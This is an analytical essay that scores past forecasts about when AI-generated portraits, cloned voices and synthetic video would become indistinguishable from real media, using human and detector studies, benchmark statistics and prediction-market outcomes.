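Suppose someone in 2018 had given an 80% chance that, by the end of 2025, untrained people would be unable to tell AI portraits from photographs. That forecast would be right, with a Brier score of 0.04, if graded on the experiment by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, but wrong, with a score of 0.64, if graded on Kim and Kim's. Both experiments are large, used faces, and came out within three months of each other.

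Pavão's experiment would not fully settle whether the forecast was right. An accuracy of 54% is close to guessing, and the paper's title supports the forecaster. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about 52% to just over 55%, so the result is above chance and narrowly fails an equivalence test with a five-point margin.

Someone grading the forecast from summaries alone would probably judge it correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI content became harder to distinguish during 2025 and that people often identify deepfakes no better than chance. It also shows images that four generators, released between March 2022 and November 2025, produced from the same prompt about a lab meeting. The images clearly become more realistic, but the comparison doesn't measure how often people would mistake the last one for a photograph.

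The forecaster and a sceptic could have avoided most of this dispute by agreeing in 2018 on how to choose the images. They could have agreed to use, for example, the first picture from each of the three most popular generators in 2025, without knowing which those would be. The selection method would probably have affected the verdict more than moving the deadline by a year or two.

### Programs as judges

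Programs are sometimes far better than people at recognising AI images. In the experiment by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, one program correctly classified about 97% of the faces and another about 79%, while people did no better than guessing. Microsoft's detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI images.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues then showed about 1,900 people 70 short videos of a person talking. Here people did better than the programs. They were right 63% of the time, while the programs were near chance. The researchers are still trying to find out what people noticed that the programs missed.

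Detection programs can also fail badly on still images from unfamiliar generators. Tan and colleagues tested three specialised detectors on their 1,200 synthetic pictures, and detection rates ranged from zero to 9%. They also tested four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which never labelled a genuine photograph as fake. On average, though, these models caught only 44% of the synthetic pictures and 6% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

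The general-purpose models made many of their errors because their threshold for calling an image fake was too high. When Tan and colleagues used the models' stated confidence to rank the pictures from most to least synthetic-looking, Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for people. But its cutoff was so high that it labelled 42% of the fakes as real.

General-purpose models improved quickly at detecting AI portraits in 2026. Kim and colleagues gave 19 of them the portraits from the earlier experiment, with the same kind of practice examples. The best of the 14 models they tested in June had a balanced accuracy of 87%, about the same as people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later they tested five new models, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%, clearly above the 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait but also labelled 23% of the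 real photographs as AI, so its balanced accuracy was 88.6%.

The result was similar when the researchers changed the practice examples. Over five runs, Sol averaged 92.1% and Fable 5 averaged 91.9%, although Sol fell to 84.5% in one. The portraits had been online since August 2025 in files that revealed which were real, so the models may have been trained on some of them. The generated portraits also came from generators that were a year old by the time of the test, so a high score doesn't establish that either model could recognise the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image that earlier models nearly always missed.

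## Did synthetic voices become indistinguishable when forecast?

Synthetic voices took longer to become convincing than the boldest forecasters of 2017 and 2018 expected. By 2025, untrained listeners could hardly tell short clips of cloned voices from recordings of real people, but they still recognised AI systems most of the time in spoken conversation. Several of the early forecasts are too vague to score, partly because they didn't distinguish sounding human from sounding like a particular person.

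### Forecasts from 2016 to 2018

In September 2016 Google DeepMind introduced WaveNet, a neural network that generates speech directly as a sound wave. *WaveNet* (2016) reports that the network more than halved the gap in listeners' ratings between natural speech and the best earlier system, although it sometimes stressed the wrong words. Two months later Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a research project that needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech to imitate their voice reading any typed text. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) predicted that recorded voice evidence would "never quite be the same again".

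In April 2017 the Montreal start-up Lyrebird announced that it could copy a voice from a one-minute recording. Its co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson expected synthetic speech to become indistinguishable from real speech in "a matter of years" (Lomas, 2017, *Lyrebird is a voice mimic for the fake news era*). Steve Weber, a Berkeley professor quoted in KQED's *Coming Soon*, thought it was already close and could be "fundamentally indistinguishable, at least by the human ear" within a year. In Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that convincing real-time copies were still a few years away, and that people who checked a recording would probably still be able to tell whether someone had tampered with it.

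Allen and Chan (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, warned that AI forgeries of audio and video were rapidly improving and getting cheaper, and would undermine trust in many institutions. By January 2018 some people thought synthetic voices already passed for human, as in the World Economic Forum's *Google has created an AI that sounds indistinguishable from humans* (2018). That May, IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces* quoted a software analyst who thought existing technology could plausibly fool "a large group of people".

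Two systems from 2017 show why it matters exactly what a forecast predicted. Lyrebird's demonstrations sounded robotic, but KQED noted that listeners could most likely recognise Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Google's Tacotron 2, the subject of the World Economic Forum's headline, sounded much more human, but it had learned one professional speaker's voice from 24.6 hours of recordings. Most of the warnings were about fully human-sounding copies of any voice a user chose, which neither system could produce.

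### What engineers mean by "human level"

Speech engineers usually measure quality with a mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 to 5, typically for how natural it sounds, and the engineers average the ratings. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) reports scores of 4.53 for Tacotron 2 and 4.58 for recordings of the real speaker, with overlapping margins of error.

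But Shen and colleagues also asked people to compare the real and synthetic clips side by side, on a scale from −3 (the synthetic clip is much worse) to 3 (it is much better). The average over 800 ratings was −0.27, with a margin of error of 0.155. Listeners slightly but reliably preferred the real voice, so the paper behind the "indistinguishable" headline contained good evidence against it. They preferred the real voice mainly because Tacotron 2 occasionally mispronounced a word.

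An MOS also means little outside the test that produced it. In a test described in *Flowtron* (2020), listeners rated how pleasant clips sounded, comparing real speech with a rebuilt version of Tacotron 2 that used another speaker's voice. The synthetic speech scored 3.52 and the real speech 4.27. The original Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in a different test, so its higher score doesn't show that it sounded better than a person. *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025) recommends treating published scores as approximate for this reason.

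The Microsoft paper *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter rule for human-level speech. For each of at least 50 sentences, at least 20 native speakers should compare the synthetic clip side by side with a human recording. The system reaches human level on those sentences if the average preference is close to zero and the difference is not statistically significant.

The side-by-side comparison was much more sensitive. When Tan, Chen and colleagues retested an earlier system called VITS, it had an MOS of 4.49 against 4.52 for the recordings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Side by side against the recordings, it scored −0.19, which was significant (p = 0.0003). Their own system scored −0.01, with no significant difference.

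This is better evidence than two similar MOS values, but under this rule, failing to find a difference still counts as proof of parity. An equivalence test would be more convincing. The comparison also measures which clip people think is better, rather than which one they think is human. If half the listeners prefer the synthetic voice because it is smooth and the other half prefer the real one because it is expressive, the average is zero even if everyone can tell them apart.

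### Why short sentences came first

Tan, Chen and colleagues limited their claim to a set of sentences read aloud in a single voice, which is about the easiest material for a speech system. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that their test sentences shared patterns and common words with the training data, which may have raised Tacotron 2's score. Its MOS fell to 4.15 on news headlines. Shen and colleagues also judged that 23 sentences in a separate set of 100 had unnatural stress or pitch.

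A sentence heard by itself can also sound right in many different ways, but in a conversation the right emphasis and tone depend on what the other person has just said. The voice company Sesame, which described its approach in Iribe and Kumar's *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (2025), found evidence of this with its own system. Dataconomy (2025) reports that listeners in blind tests couldn't reliably tell isolated clips from real speech, but preferred the human version when they heard the clips as part of a conversation.

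The gap is much larger when a machine has to hold the conversation itself. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 28 people talk aloud with nine AI systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversations usually lasted 20 to 60 seconds. Then 397 people listened to recordings of these conversations and of others between two humans, and decided whether the second speaker was human. They had made 2,968 judgments by September 2025.

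Listeners judged the AI systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Even pairing the best AI score with the lower human score puts listeners' balanced accuracy at about 70%. Li and colleagues set the pass mark at 50%, which no system reached. The best system slightly exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast.

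Some features of the test helped the machines. Li and colleagues removed conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI and evened out the pauses between speakers. They also dropped many human conversations with interruptions, because many of the systems can't yet interrupt as people do. The listeners only overheard the conversations and couldn't ask questions. But the systems were ordinary voice assistants given short spoken instructions, and a developer who wanted one to pass as human could probably do better. All nine systems were also more than a year old by December 2026.

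In a third group of recordings, speech programs read out scripted conversations, some of which were lightly edited transcripts of real people talking. Listeners took these voices for human more often than most of the conversational systems but less often than real people, so both the sound of the machines' voices and the way they conversed seem to have helped listeners identify them.

Ratings on 18 traits support this. The systems came close to people on logic, memory and pronunciation, but their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they expressed emotion poorly, and they rarely said "um" or took audible breaths. Baumann had noticed in 2017 that Lyrebird's voices also lacked breathing sounds.

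The listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and the least familiar 64%. Familiarity with chatbots made no such difference in Jones and Bergen's text-based Turing test. Perhaps a mechanical tone of voice is easier to learn to recognise than a machine's writing style, at least when the machine is given a good persona.

### Is it human, and is it that person?

A cloned voice also has to sound like a particular person. Microsoft's VALL-E 2 can copy a voice it wasn't trained on from a recording as short as three seconds, and *VALL-E 2* (2024) claims "human parity" in its title. The paper's main test used audiobook passages of four to ten seconds, and 20 native speakers of American English rated the results.

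The paper also used a speaker-verification program, which scores the similarity of two voices from −1 to 1. Two genuine recordings of the same person scored 0.78 on average, while a genuine recording and a clone scored 0.64. Nearly half of that gap came from the compression method that VALL-E 2 uses, since genuine recordings fell to 0.72 when the researchers compressed and rebuilt them. The clones were therefore measurably less similar to the speakers' voices than genuine recordings were, although a person might not hear the difference.

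Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) reported two listening tests in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. In the first, listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they thought it was the same person about 80% of the time. In the second, they heard one clip and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified about 60% of the AI voices.

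The 80% is how often listeners matched a clone to the speaker it copied, not how often they took a clone for human. A listener can notice that a clip is synthetic and still recognize whose voice it copies, as people did with Lyrebird's Obama. The natural benchmark is how often listeners match two genuine recordings of the same person, which they often fail to do when they don't know the speaker.

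Lavan and colleagues (2025) looked at the first question in more detail in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They compared recordings of real people with clones of real people's voices and with synthetic voices not based on any particular person.

| Voice | Listeners called it human | Balanced accuracy against real voices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real person | 62% | – |
| Clone of a real person | 58% | 52% |
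| Invented voice | 41% | 60.5% |

Listeners did barely better than guessing at recognising the clones. They could still partly recognise the invented voices, which Queen Mary University of London's title, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, does not reflect. Lavan and colleagues had wondered whether AI voices might seem more human than real ones, as some AI faces do, but found no sign of it.

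Listeners here mistook 38% of real voices for fakes, a high false-alarm rate. If listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues did so equally often, their 60% detection rate would give a balanced accuracy of 61%. The two studies' results for clones would then differ by nine points, which different recordings or cloning software could easily explain.

Both studies used strangers' voices, but the early warnings were often about voices the listener knows. KQED's report, for example, began with a phone call from a best friend or a mother. A clone of a familiar voice may be easier to spot, though a phone line removes some of the voice's fine detail, which might make it harder. A fair test would have people take phone calls from their relatives and from clones of them, without knowing which calls were real. Clones' success in these clip experiments doesn't show that they would pass such a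 test.

### Audio detectors

In 2018 a machine-learning researcher told IEEE Spectrum that no detection tool "works all the time", and that was still true in 2025. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built a test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source audio detectors had an AUROC 48% lower on its recordings than on earlier, more artificial tests. A drop that large would lower a perfect score of 1 to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as forensic analysts.

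General-purpose AI models don't appear to be a good substitute. Li and colleagues tried nine as judges of their spoken conversations, and none could reliably tell the people from the machines. The researchers then trained their own judge, which rates a recording on the 18 traits and combines the ratings into a verdict. It was much more accurate, and its users can see which traits led to each verdict.

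That method works because conversational AI systems behave differently from people. It would probably be less useful against a person who talks through voice-changing software, because the pauses, emotions and interruptions would be real. A detector there has to find traces of synthesis in the sound itself, and those can change with each new speech program.

### Early, late or too vague

| Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
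| --- | --- |
| The Register, 2016: voice evidence will never be quite the same | Too vague to score |
| De Brébisson, 2017: indistinguishable in "a matter of years" | Right for short clips and untrained listeners, but almost any date would fit |
| Weber, 2017: possibly indistinguishable to the human ear within a year | Too early by six or seven years for clones |
| Baumann, 2017: convincing real-time copies are a few years away | Hard to score, because most experiments use recorded clips |
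| Baumann, 2017: people can probably still detect tampering | Right for forensic analysts, doubtful for open-source programs |
| Allen and Chan, 2017: audio forgeries will undermine trust | No date or test |
| World Economic Forum, 2018: already indistinguishable | Wrong, since listeners preferred the real voice side by side |
| Toews, 2024: AI passes a spoken Turing test in 2025 | Too early |
| Forecasting sites, June 2026: 77% for voice-actor recordings by 2028 | Open |

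The clearest miss is a prediction made in late 2024 by the Forbes columnist Rob Toews. He said that in 2025 an AI system would talk so skilfully and fluidly that people couldn't distinguish it from a human speaker. A Manifold market, *An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, was to follow Toews's own year-end verdict, and it resolved "no" in December 2025. Li and colleagues' results support that outcome.

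In another Manifold market, traders bet on whether human narration of audiobooks would become mostly unnecessary before 2026. Its creator resolved it "yes" in March 2025 on personal judgment, after users had asked how necessity would be decided. One trader had given only a 25% chance that narrators would become completely unnecessary, which the trader took to mean that AI was indistinguishable from them. Both the "yes" and the trader's doubts could be reasonable, because AI could replace most narrators while still being distinguishable from them.

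AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 77% chance in June 2026 that AI would produce "indistinguishable voice actor recordings by 2028". This open forecast has the same weakness, because the timeline doesn't specify who has to be unable to tell the difference. If untrained listeners and short clips are enough, AI has very nearly done it already. If the judge has to be an expert, as in the similar survey task that Alexander lists, the question is still unsettled. The choice of listener could therefore decide whether the forecast earns a Brier score of 0.05 or 0.59.

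Lyu (2025), who studies deepfakes, wrote that fake faces, voices and bodies had improved in 2025 far beyond what many experts expected a few years earlier. The people quoted about voices in 2017 didn't underestimate progress. Weber expected more than engineers delivered, and de Brébisson's guess was about right. They made their forecasts just after WaveNet, when quality was improving very quickly. The remaining problems, such as putting the right feeling into a reply, took much longer to solve than making a single sentence sound natural.

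## Did "perfect" fake video arrive when experts said it would?

Fake video did not become perfect by 2020 or 2022, the years given in the best-documented expert forecasts. By 2026, viewers did no better than chance at recognising short, silent clips from one generator, but they still had some success recognising most other generated video. Programs trained on recent examples could also recognise much of it.

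### Two forecasts in three days

Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California and a leading maker of deepfakes, told a conference at MIT on 18 September 2019 that deepfakes would be perfect in "two to three years", according to MIT Technology Review. He said there would then be "no way to tell if it's real or not".

In the deepfake he showed there, a program put Vladimir Putin's face on a performer during a live interview. According to Axios' *Bogus Putin interview reveals a real deepfake threat* (2019), it wouldn't have fooled anyone. The synthetic face stopped at the forehead, so the fake Putin had the performer's hair, and his mouth often looked odd. Prerecorded deepfakes were more convincing but usually took a lot of time and adjustment.

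Two days later, Li said on CNBC that ordinary people would be able to make "perfectly real" deepfakes in six to 12 months. Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer* recounts that when CNBC asked what had changed, he said he had to "recalibrate" because of the growing attention to deepfakes and the popularity of Zao, a Chinese app that puts the user's face into scenes from films and television. According to Business Insider, he also told CNBC that researchers in some ways already knew how to make perfect deepfakes, and that it was "only a matter of training with more data and implementing it".

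Zao doesn't explain the change very well. It came out on 30 August and became the most downloaded app in China's iOS store that weekend, according to WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019), so Li had almost three weeks to take it into account before the conference. His second forecast was also for something harder, perfect deepfakes made by the public, which would presumably come after a laboratory had made one. Yet the date he gave was at least a year earlier than the one he had just given for perfect deepfakes in general.

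Li made three claims, some of which could prove right and others wrong: viewers would not be able to tell the fake videos from real ones, no program would be able to detect the fakes, and ordinary people would be able to make them. Counting from the day he made each forecast, his first ran out between September 2021 and September 2022, and his second between March and September 2020.

### Face swaps at the deadline

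According to MEL Magazine, Li's second forecast was about face-swapping, so the fairest test is whether viewers could recognise the face swaps of the time. An experiment in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) provides useful evidence, though it was mainly about newer generators. Volunteers watched 30 silent five-second clips and judged whether each was real or fake, without knowing that half were fake. About 118 people took part, mostly students at technical universities, and some took the test more than once.

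A third of the clips came from an older collection of face swaps and animated faces. It included swaps from a dataset published in 2020, which viewers six years later recognised as fake 40 times out of 84 (48%). They called only 24.5% of the collection's real clips fake, so the 2020 swaps weren't perfect, and viewers' balanced accuracy on them was about 62%. The collection's fakes came from 22 sources, and viewers caught between 42% and 97% of the clips from each, so no source's fakes passed as easily as real video.

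The best fakes of 2020 may have come closer. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) cites a 2020 finding that good-quality deepfakes fooled untrained viewers 75.5% of the time. If those viewers also called about a quarter of real videos fake, as Shykula and colleagues' viewers did, they did no better than chance. Li's forecast about viewers was too early for typical face swaps, but it might have been right for carefully chosen ones.

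### Runway's thousand viewers

By 2025, video generators could make entire scenes, rather than only swap faces in existing footage. Runway, which sells one of these generators, published *The Turing Reel*, a test of its Gen-4.5 model, on 22 January 2026. It reports that over 90% of the 1,043 participants "could not reliably distinguish" the model's output from real video.

Runway took real stock clips of people, animals, nature and cities, and gave the first frame of each to Gen-4.5, which generated a continuation. Each participant saw ten real and ten generated clips, all five seconds long, and had up to ten seconds to view each one. Participants were right 57.1% of the time. They identified 56.1% of the generated clips and mistook 42% of the real ones for AI.

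The 90% figure comes from a pass mark. Runway counted people as able to tell the difference if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, because someone who guesses would rarely do that well. Only 99 people (9.5%) passed. But with just 20 clips, someone who can partly tell the difference will usually fail as well. If a person's true accuracy is p, the chance of passing is

P(at least 15 right) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 15 to 20

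where C(20, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 20 clips right. The table shows how many people would pass if everyone had the same true accuracy.

| Everyone's true accuracy | Share who would pass | Passes among 1,043 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 2.1% | 22 |
| 57.1% (the observed average) | 8.0% | 83 |
| 70% | 41.6% | 434 |

The 99 passes are far more than guessing would produce, but only 16 more than expected if everyone had exactly the average ability. That surplus is weak evidence that some people were better than others, since luck alone would produce one at least that large about one time in 25. The 9.5% therefore doesn't measure the share of people who can recognise AI video. Even if everyone could identify 70% of clips in the long run, Runway would still have reported that most people failed.

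The pooled result, based on 20,860 judgments, is much more informative. The 90% confidence interval for participants' accuracy runs from about 56.5% to 57.7%, which is clearly above chance and entirely outside the five-point margin around chance that an equivalence test might use. Runway's data are therefore good evidence that viewers could, to some extent, tell Gen-4.5's clips from real ones.

Participants also did about equally well on real and generated clips, which shows only that they had little bias towards one answer. Runway argues that this means they had no systematic way of detecting AI, but someone who recognised every clip would do equally well on both kinds too.

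Runway has an obvious interest in the result. It published the study the same week it released Gen-4.5's image-to-video feature, and Drew's news report *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds* covered the finding together with the model's launch. The design was mostly fair, though. Runway generated each clip once, with default settings, and didn't replace bad ones, but it chose the scenes, aiming for the kinds of content its customers often want.

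Its practical conclusion, that people can't rely on their eyes, is also reasonable. When participants called a clip AI, they were right 57% of the time, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time because half the clips were AI. That small an advantage over guessing is easy to measure across a thousand people, but it is little help to someone trying to tell whether a particular video is real.

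### What DF26 measured

Shykula and colleagues tested more generators on a narrower subject, videos of one person speaking. They had an AI model describe each of 271 real clips and gave the descriptions to seven generators, which made 2,420 matching fakes. Three of the generators also made versions from the first frame of the real clip.

The paper's subtitle is *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. It reports that viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and describes this as near chance. (The paper's counts for individual generators add up to a slightly lower figure, 51.1%.) But 50% is the wrong comparison, because viewers called only 24% of the real clips fake. The balanced accuracy is

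(52.6% + 100% − 24.0%) / 2 = 64.3%

This is better than the 57% in Runway's study, even though Runway's participants caught a slightly larger share of the fakes, partly because they were much more likely to label any clip as AI, including the real ones.

Shykula and colleagues do use the right comparison in their supplementary material, for clips that the open-source generator LTX 2.3 made from first frames. Viewers called these clips fake only 27 times out of 107 (25.2%), almost exactly as often as they called real clips fake. The balanced accuracy is 50.6%, with a 90% interval of about 47% to 54% if the answers were independent, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin. The result deserves some caution because many answers came from the same people and this was the hardest of ten sets of clips. Still, it is the best evidence that Li's "perfect" video has arrived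 for untrained viewers, at least in five-second clips without sound.

The generators that people like best are not necessarily the hardest to detect. Shykula and colleagues list each generator's rating on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which is based on which of two clips people prefer. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest rating of the seven generators, yet viewers recognized 77% of its clips as fake. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, and viewers recognized 43% of the clips it made from descriptions. Roca and colleagues suspected a similar pattern in AI images.

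### Why the studies disagree

Sarfraz and colleagues compared three ways of making AI video. They showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips, all without sound. Google's Veo 3 made six of the AI clips from text descriptions, LTX Video made six from still images, and Wan VACE made six by outpainting, which extends real footage beyond its original borders.

| Method | AI clips caught | Balanced accuracy |
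| --- | --- | --- |
| Image-to-video | 79% | 71.5% |
| Outpainting | 49% | 56.5% |
| Text-to-video | 43% | 53.5% |

Viewers called 36% of the real clips AI. They called clips from each of the three methods AI more often than that, so they did better than chance with all three, even though they caught fewer than half the clips from two of them. Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but their figures don't support this. Viewers answered "AI" only about 46% of the time, although half the clips were AI. The bias seems to apply only to nature scenes, where viewers took about half of the real clips for AI.

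Clips made from images were by far the easiest to recognise in Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, but the hardest in *DF26*. For the three generators that could make clips from either a first frame or text, viewers recognised 35% of the first-frame clips and 47% of the text clips.

The most likely reason is that Sarfraz and colleagues used a different generator for each method, Google's Veo 3 for text-to-video and an early version of LTX for image-to-video, so their results can't separate the effect of the method from that of the generator. Shykula and colleagues ran both methods on the same generators, so their comparison is better evidence about the methods. Starting from a real frame probably helps because the face, clothes and background are already right, and a generator has little time to spoil them in five seconds.

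Selection may also have affected the results. Sarfraz and colleagues had five designers make several versions of each clip and keep the best. They used only six clips per method, so one or two unconvincing clips could have changed a method's score considerably.

The clips that viewers couldn't recognise as fake in *DF26* came from a later version of LTX. Viewers caught 79% in 2025 and 25% in 2026. Some of that fall surely reflects a year's progress, but the clips also showed different things, and viewers in the later study were less inclined to call any video fake.

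How easily viewers spot a fake video can depend as much on what it shows as on which generator made it. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 adults real and AI clips of physical events, such as a dispenser pouring juice into a glass. The viewers watched each clip twice and were right 78.4% of the time. The AI clips came from Veo 3.1, which also made some of the clips of people talking in *DF26*. Viewers in that study caught 47% of the Veo 3.1 clips, for a balanced accuracy of about 62%.

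Viewers can check whether physical events look right. In the juice clip, for example, the level in the dispenser stays the same while the juice pours out. Eye tracking showed that people mostly watched the stream on the first viewing and paid more attention to the level on the second. Watching twice may therefore have helped, but the researchers can't say by how much because they didn't ask for a judgment after the first viewing.

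The studies disagree on whether people are easy or hard to fake. Participants in Runway's study were most accurate on clips of people, at 58% to 65%, and were wrong more often than right about animals and architecture. *Seeing is no longer Believing* (2026), a student poster from Maastricht University, reports that 109 participants were right about 52.4% of clips from Google's and OpenAI's generators, which it describes as random guessing. They had the most trouble with clips of people.

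Most of these tests leave out sound. In *Video Reality Test*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work for the same omission. This matters for a forecast like Li's, because a fake speech needs a convincing voice and lips that match it. Sound could give viewers another clue or make a good fake more persuasive.

### The best possible algorithm

In October 2019 Li told WBUR that "the best possible algorithm will not be able to distinguish" a perfect deepfake from a real video. This is a much bolder claim than the one about viewers. In the terms Sadasivan and colleagues used for text, it means the total variation distance between real and fake video is zero. A detector that works on some videos refutes the claim for those videos.

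Shykula and colleagues tested nine publicly available detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. On the older collection of face swaps and animated faces, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. Li's claim about algorithms was therefore wrong for ordinary face swaps, and remained wrong well after both of his deadlines.

The same detectors did badly on fully generated video, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.70. Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best of them, GenD-PE, on clips that HunyuanVideo had made from the first frames of official statements, a category with only 71 real clips. They tested it on the other two categories, informal talks to the camera and studio interviews.

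| Generator | Fakes caught by viewers | AUROC of the nine detectors | AUROC of GenD-PE after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 77% | 0.14 to 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75% | 0.29 to 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58% | 0.27 to 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47% | 0.21 to 0.77 | 0.96 |
| LTX 2.3, from first frames | 25% | 0.61 to 0.84 | 0.67 |

The retrained detector had never seen a clip from any of these generators, but it recognised clips from three of them very well. Most of the original failure was therefore due to old training data, as Shykula and colleagues conclude, rather than a lack of detectable differences. But retraining isn't a reliable fix. It made no real difference for Kling's clips and made GenD-PE worse at recognising LTX's. When the researchers retrained GenD-PE on LTX's clips instead, its average performance across all the generators fell slightly.

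An AUROC far below 0.5 is also a sign that fakes are detectable, as is a human score reliably below chance. The detector that got 0.14 on Grok's clips would get 0.86 if its scores were reversed. But nobody would know to reverse them for a new generator, so the detector would mislead its users.

People and detection programs seem to pick up on different things. Viewers found Grok's clips the easiest to recognise as fake, while eight of the nine detectors did worse than chance on them. People also did better than the programs in the earlier experiment with videos of a person talking. But the clips LTX generated from first frames fooled viewers completely, and every detector scored above 0.6 on them. Someone who has to check an important video would probably do best to use both viewers and detectors.

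### Fakes for everyone

Li's claim about ordinary users is the hardest to score, because it covered both how easy the fakes would be to make and how good they would look. Making them was already easy in 2019. The app Zao needed only a phone and a single photograph, and Li called its results "very, very convincing" that year. But as he pointed out, the app's makers chose the scenes, so users couldn't make a politician say whatever they liked.

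Tools that were both easy and flexible came later. In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2 with an app that let anyone in North America make high-quality clips from a few typed words, according to The New World. That December Hany Farid, a forensics expert who had worked with Li on detecting deepfakes in 2019, told WBUR (2025) that experts used to measure progress over 12 to 24 months and now measured it over 12 to 18 weeks.

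Sora ended on 24 March 2026, according to a comment on Manifold, but many other video generators were available. That same month, Shykula and colleagues bought clips from four commercial generators through one website. They didn't use the website for official statements because they thought that might break its rules. Open-source generators can be used without a website that enforces such rules. One of them, LTX 2.3, took about three minutes per clip, but it ran on a data-centre chip that few people own.

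By early 2026, a member of the public could make a short clip that viewers would take for real about half the time, and sometimes as readily as a genuine one. That was more than five years after Li's window of six to 12 months ended, and clips from most generators still fell short of "perfectly real".

### Bets on video

Traders on prediction markets have made more precise forecasts about video than Li did. AI Digest lists two of the broadest, with deadlines that appear to be December 2029 for a video Turing test and January 2030 for video that is indistinguishable from reality. The list gives only the months, but the order of its entries implies the years.

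| Event | Chance given | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic AI video of an animal in action before 2025 | 66% in September 2024, 48% in mid-December | No |
| The same before 2026 | – | No |
| A convincing video call with a synthetic person before July 2025 | 23% in May 2025 | No |
| Detection of AI photos and video "meaningfully" exists in December 2028 | 31% in December 2025 | Open |
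| Fast deepfakes of people that no method detects well, before 2030 | 68% in March 2026 | Open |
| AI passes a video Turing test, apparently by December 2029 | 84% in June 2026 | Open |
| AI video is indistinguishable from reality, apparently by January 2030 | 82% in June 2026 | Open |

The animal bets show how much the rules matter. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* required a five-second clip of an animal doing something more demanding than walking, realistic enough that fewer than 10% of casual but attentive viewers would suspect it in a compilation of supposedly real footage. The rules allowed hand-picked examples, as long as there was more than one. The 66% forecast had a Brier score of 0.44, and Manifold's later 48% forecast had a score of 0.23.

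Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* also resolved "no" under the same rules, on 30 January 2026. Its creator looked at some of the clips that traders had submitted and found none that qualified. A Dalmatian's legs passed through solid objects on an obstacle course, a leaping whale was on screen for less than five seconds, and a mountain goat moved like a rag doll.

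Eight days earlier, Runway had reported that people were wrong more often than right about its animal clips. Both conclusions can be correct, because Runway's model started from a real frame and the animals didn't have to do anything difficult. The market's creator also looked for faults much more carefully than participants who had ten seconds per clip. The 10% rule only makes sense for viewers who aren't thinking about AI. Even real footage would have failed it with Runway's participants, who were looking for AI and suspected 42% of the real clips.

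Manifold's *Will I have a convincing video call with a fully synthetic AI* set an easier standard of realism. The synthetic person had to be only "somewhat lifelike", but had to keep up a conversation for more than five minutes at roughly human speed. Traders gave this a 23% chance in May 2025, and they were right to doubt it. As with voices, a machine that can make a convincing short clip may still be unable to hold a convincing conversation.

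That result bears on the 84% for a video Turing test. AI Digest doesn't give the rules for that test, or for the 82% on video that is indistinguishable from reality. If untrained viewers and silent five-second clips are enough, one generator has arguably passed already. If the test is a live call with a suspicious judge, the failed bet of 2025 is a better guide to how far the technology still had to go. The creator of Manifold's *Will photo/video "AI detection" meaningfully exist in December 2028?* was open about this sort of problem, admitting to "just figuring it as I go".

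The rules for Manifold's *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?* are much clearer. Each clip must show people doing or saying normal things for less than a minute, and take no more than five minutes and $1,000 of computing to make. The answer is "no" if the market's creator knows of a method that misses fewer than 15% of the fakes and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of the real videos. The answer could be "yes" even if the best method had a balanced accuracy of almost 85%, in which case the fakes would be far from fully indistinguishable.

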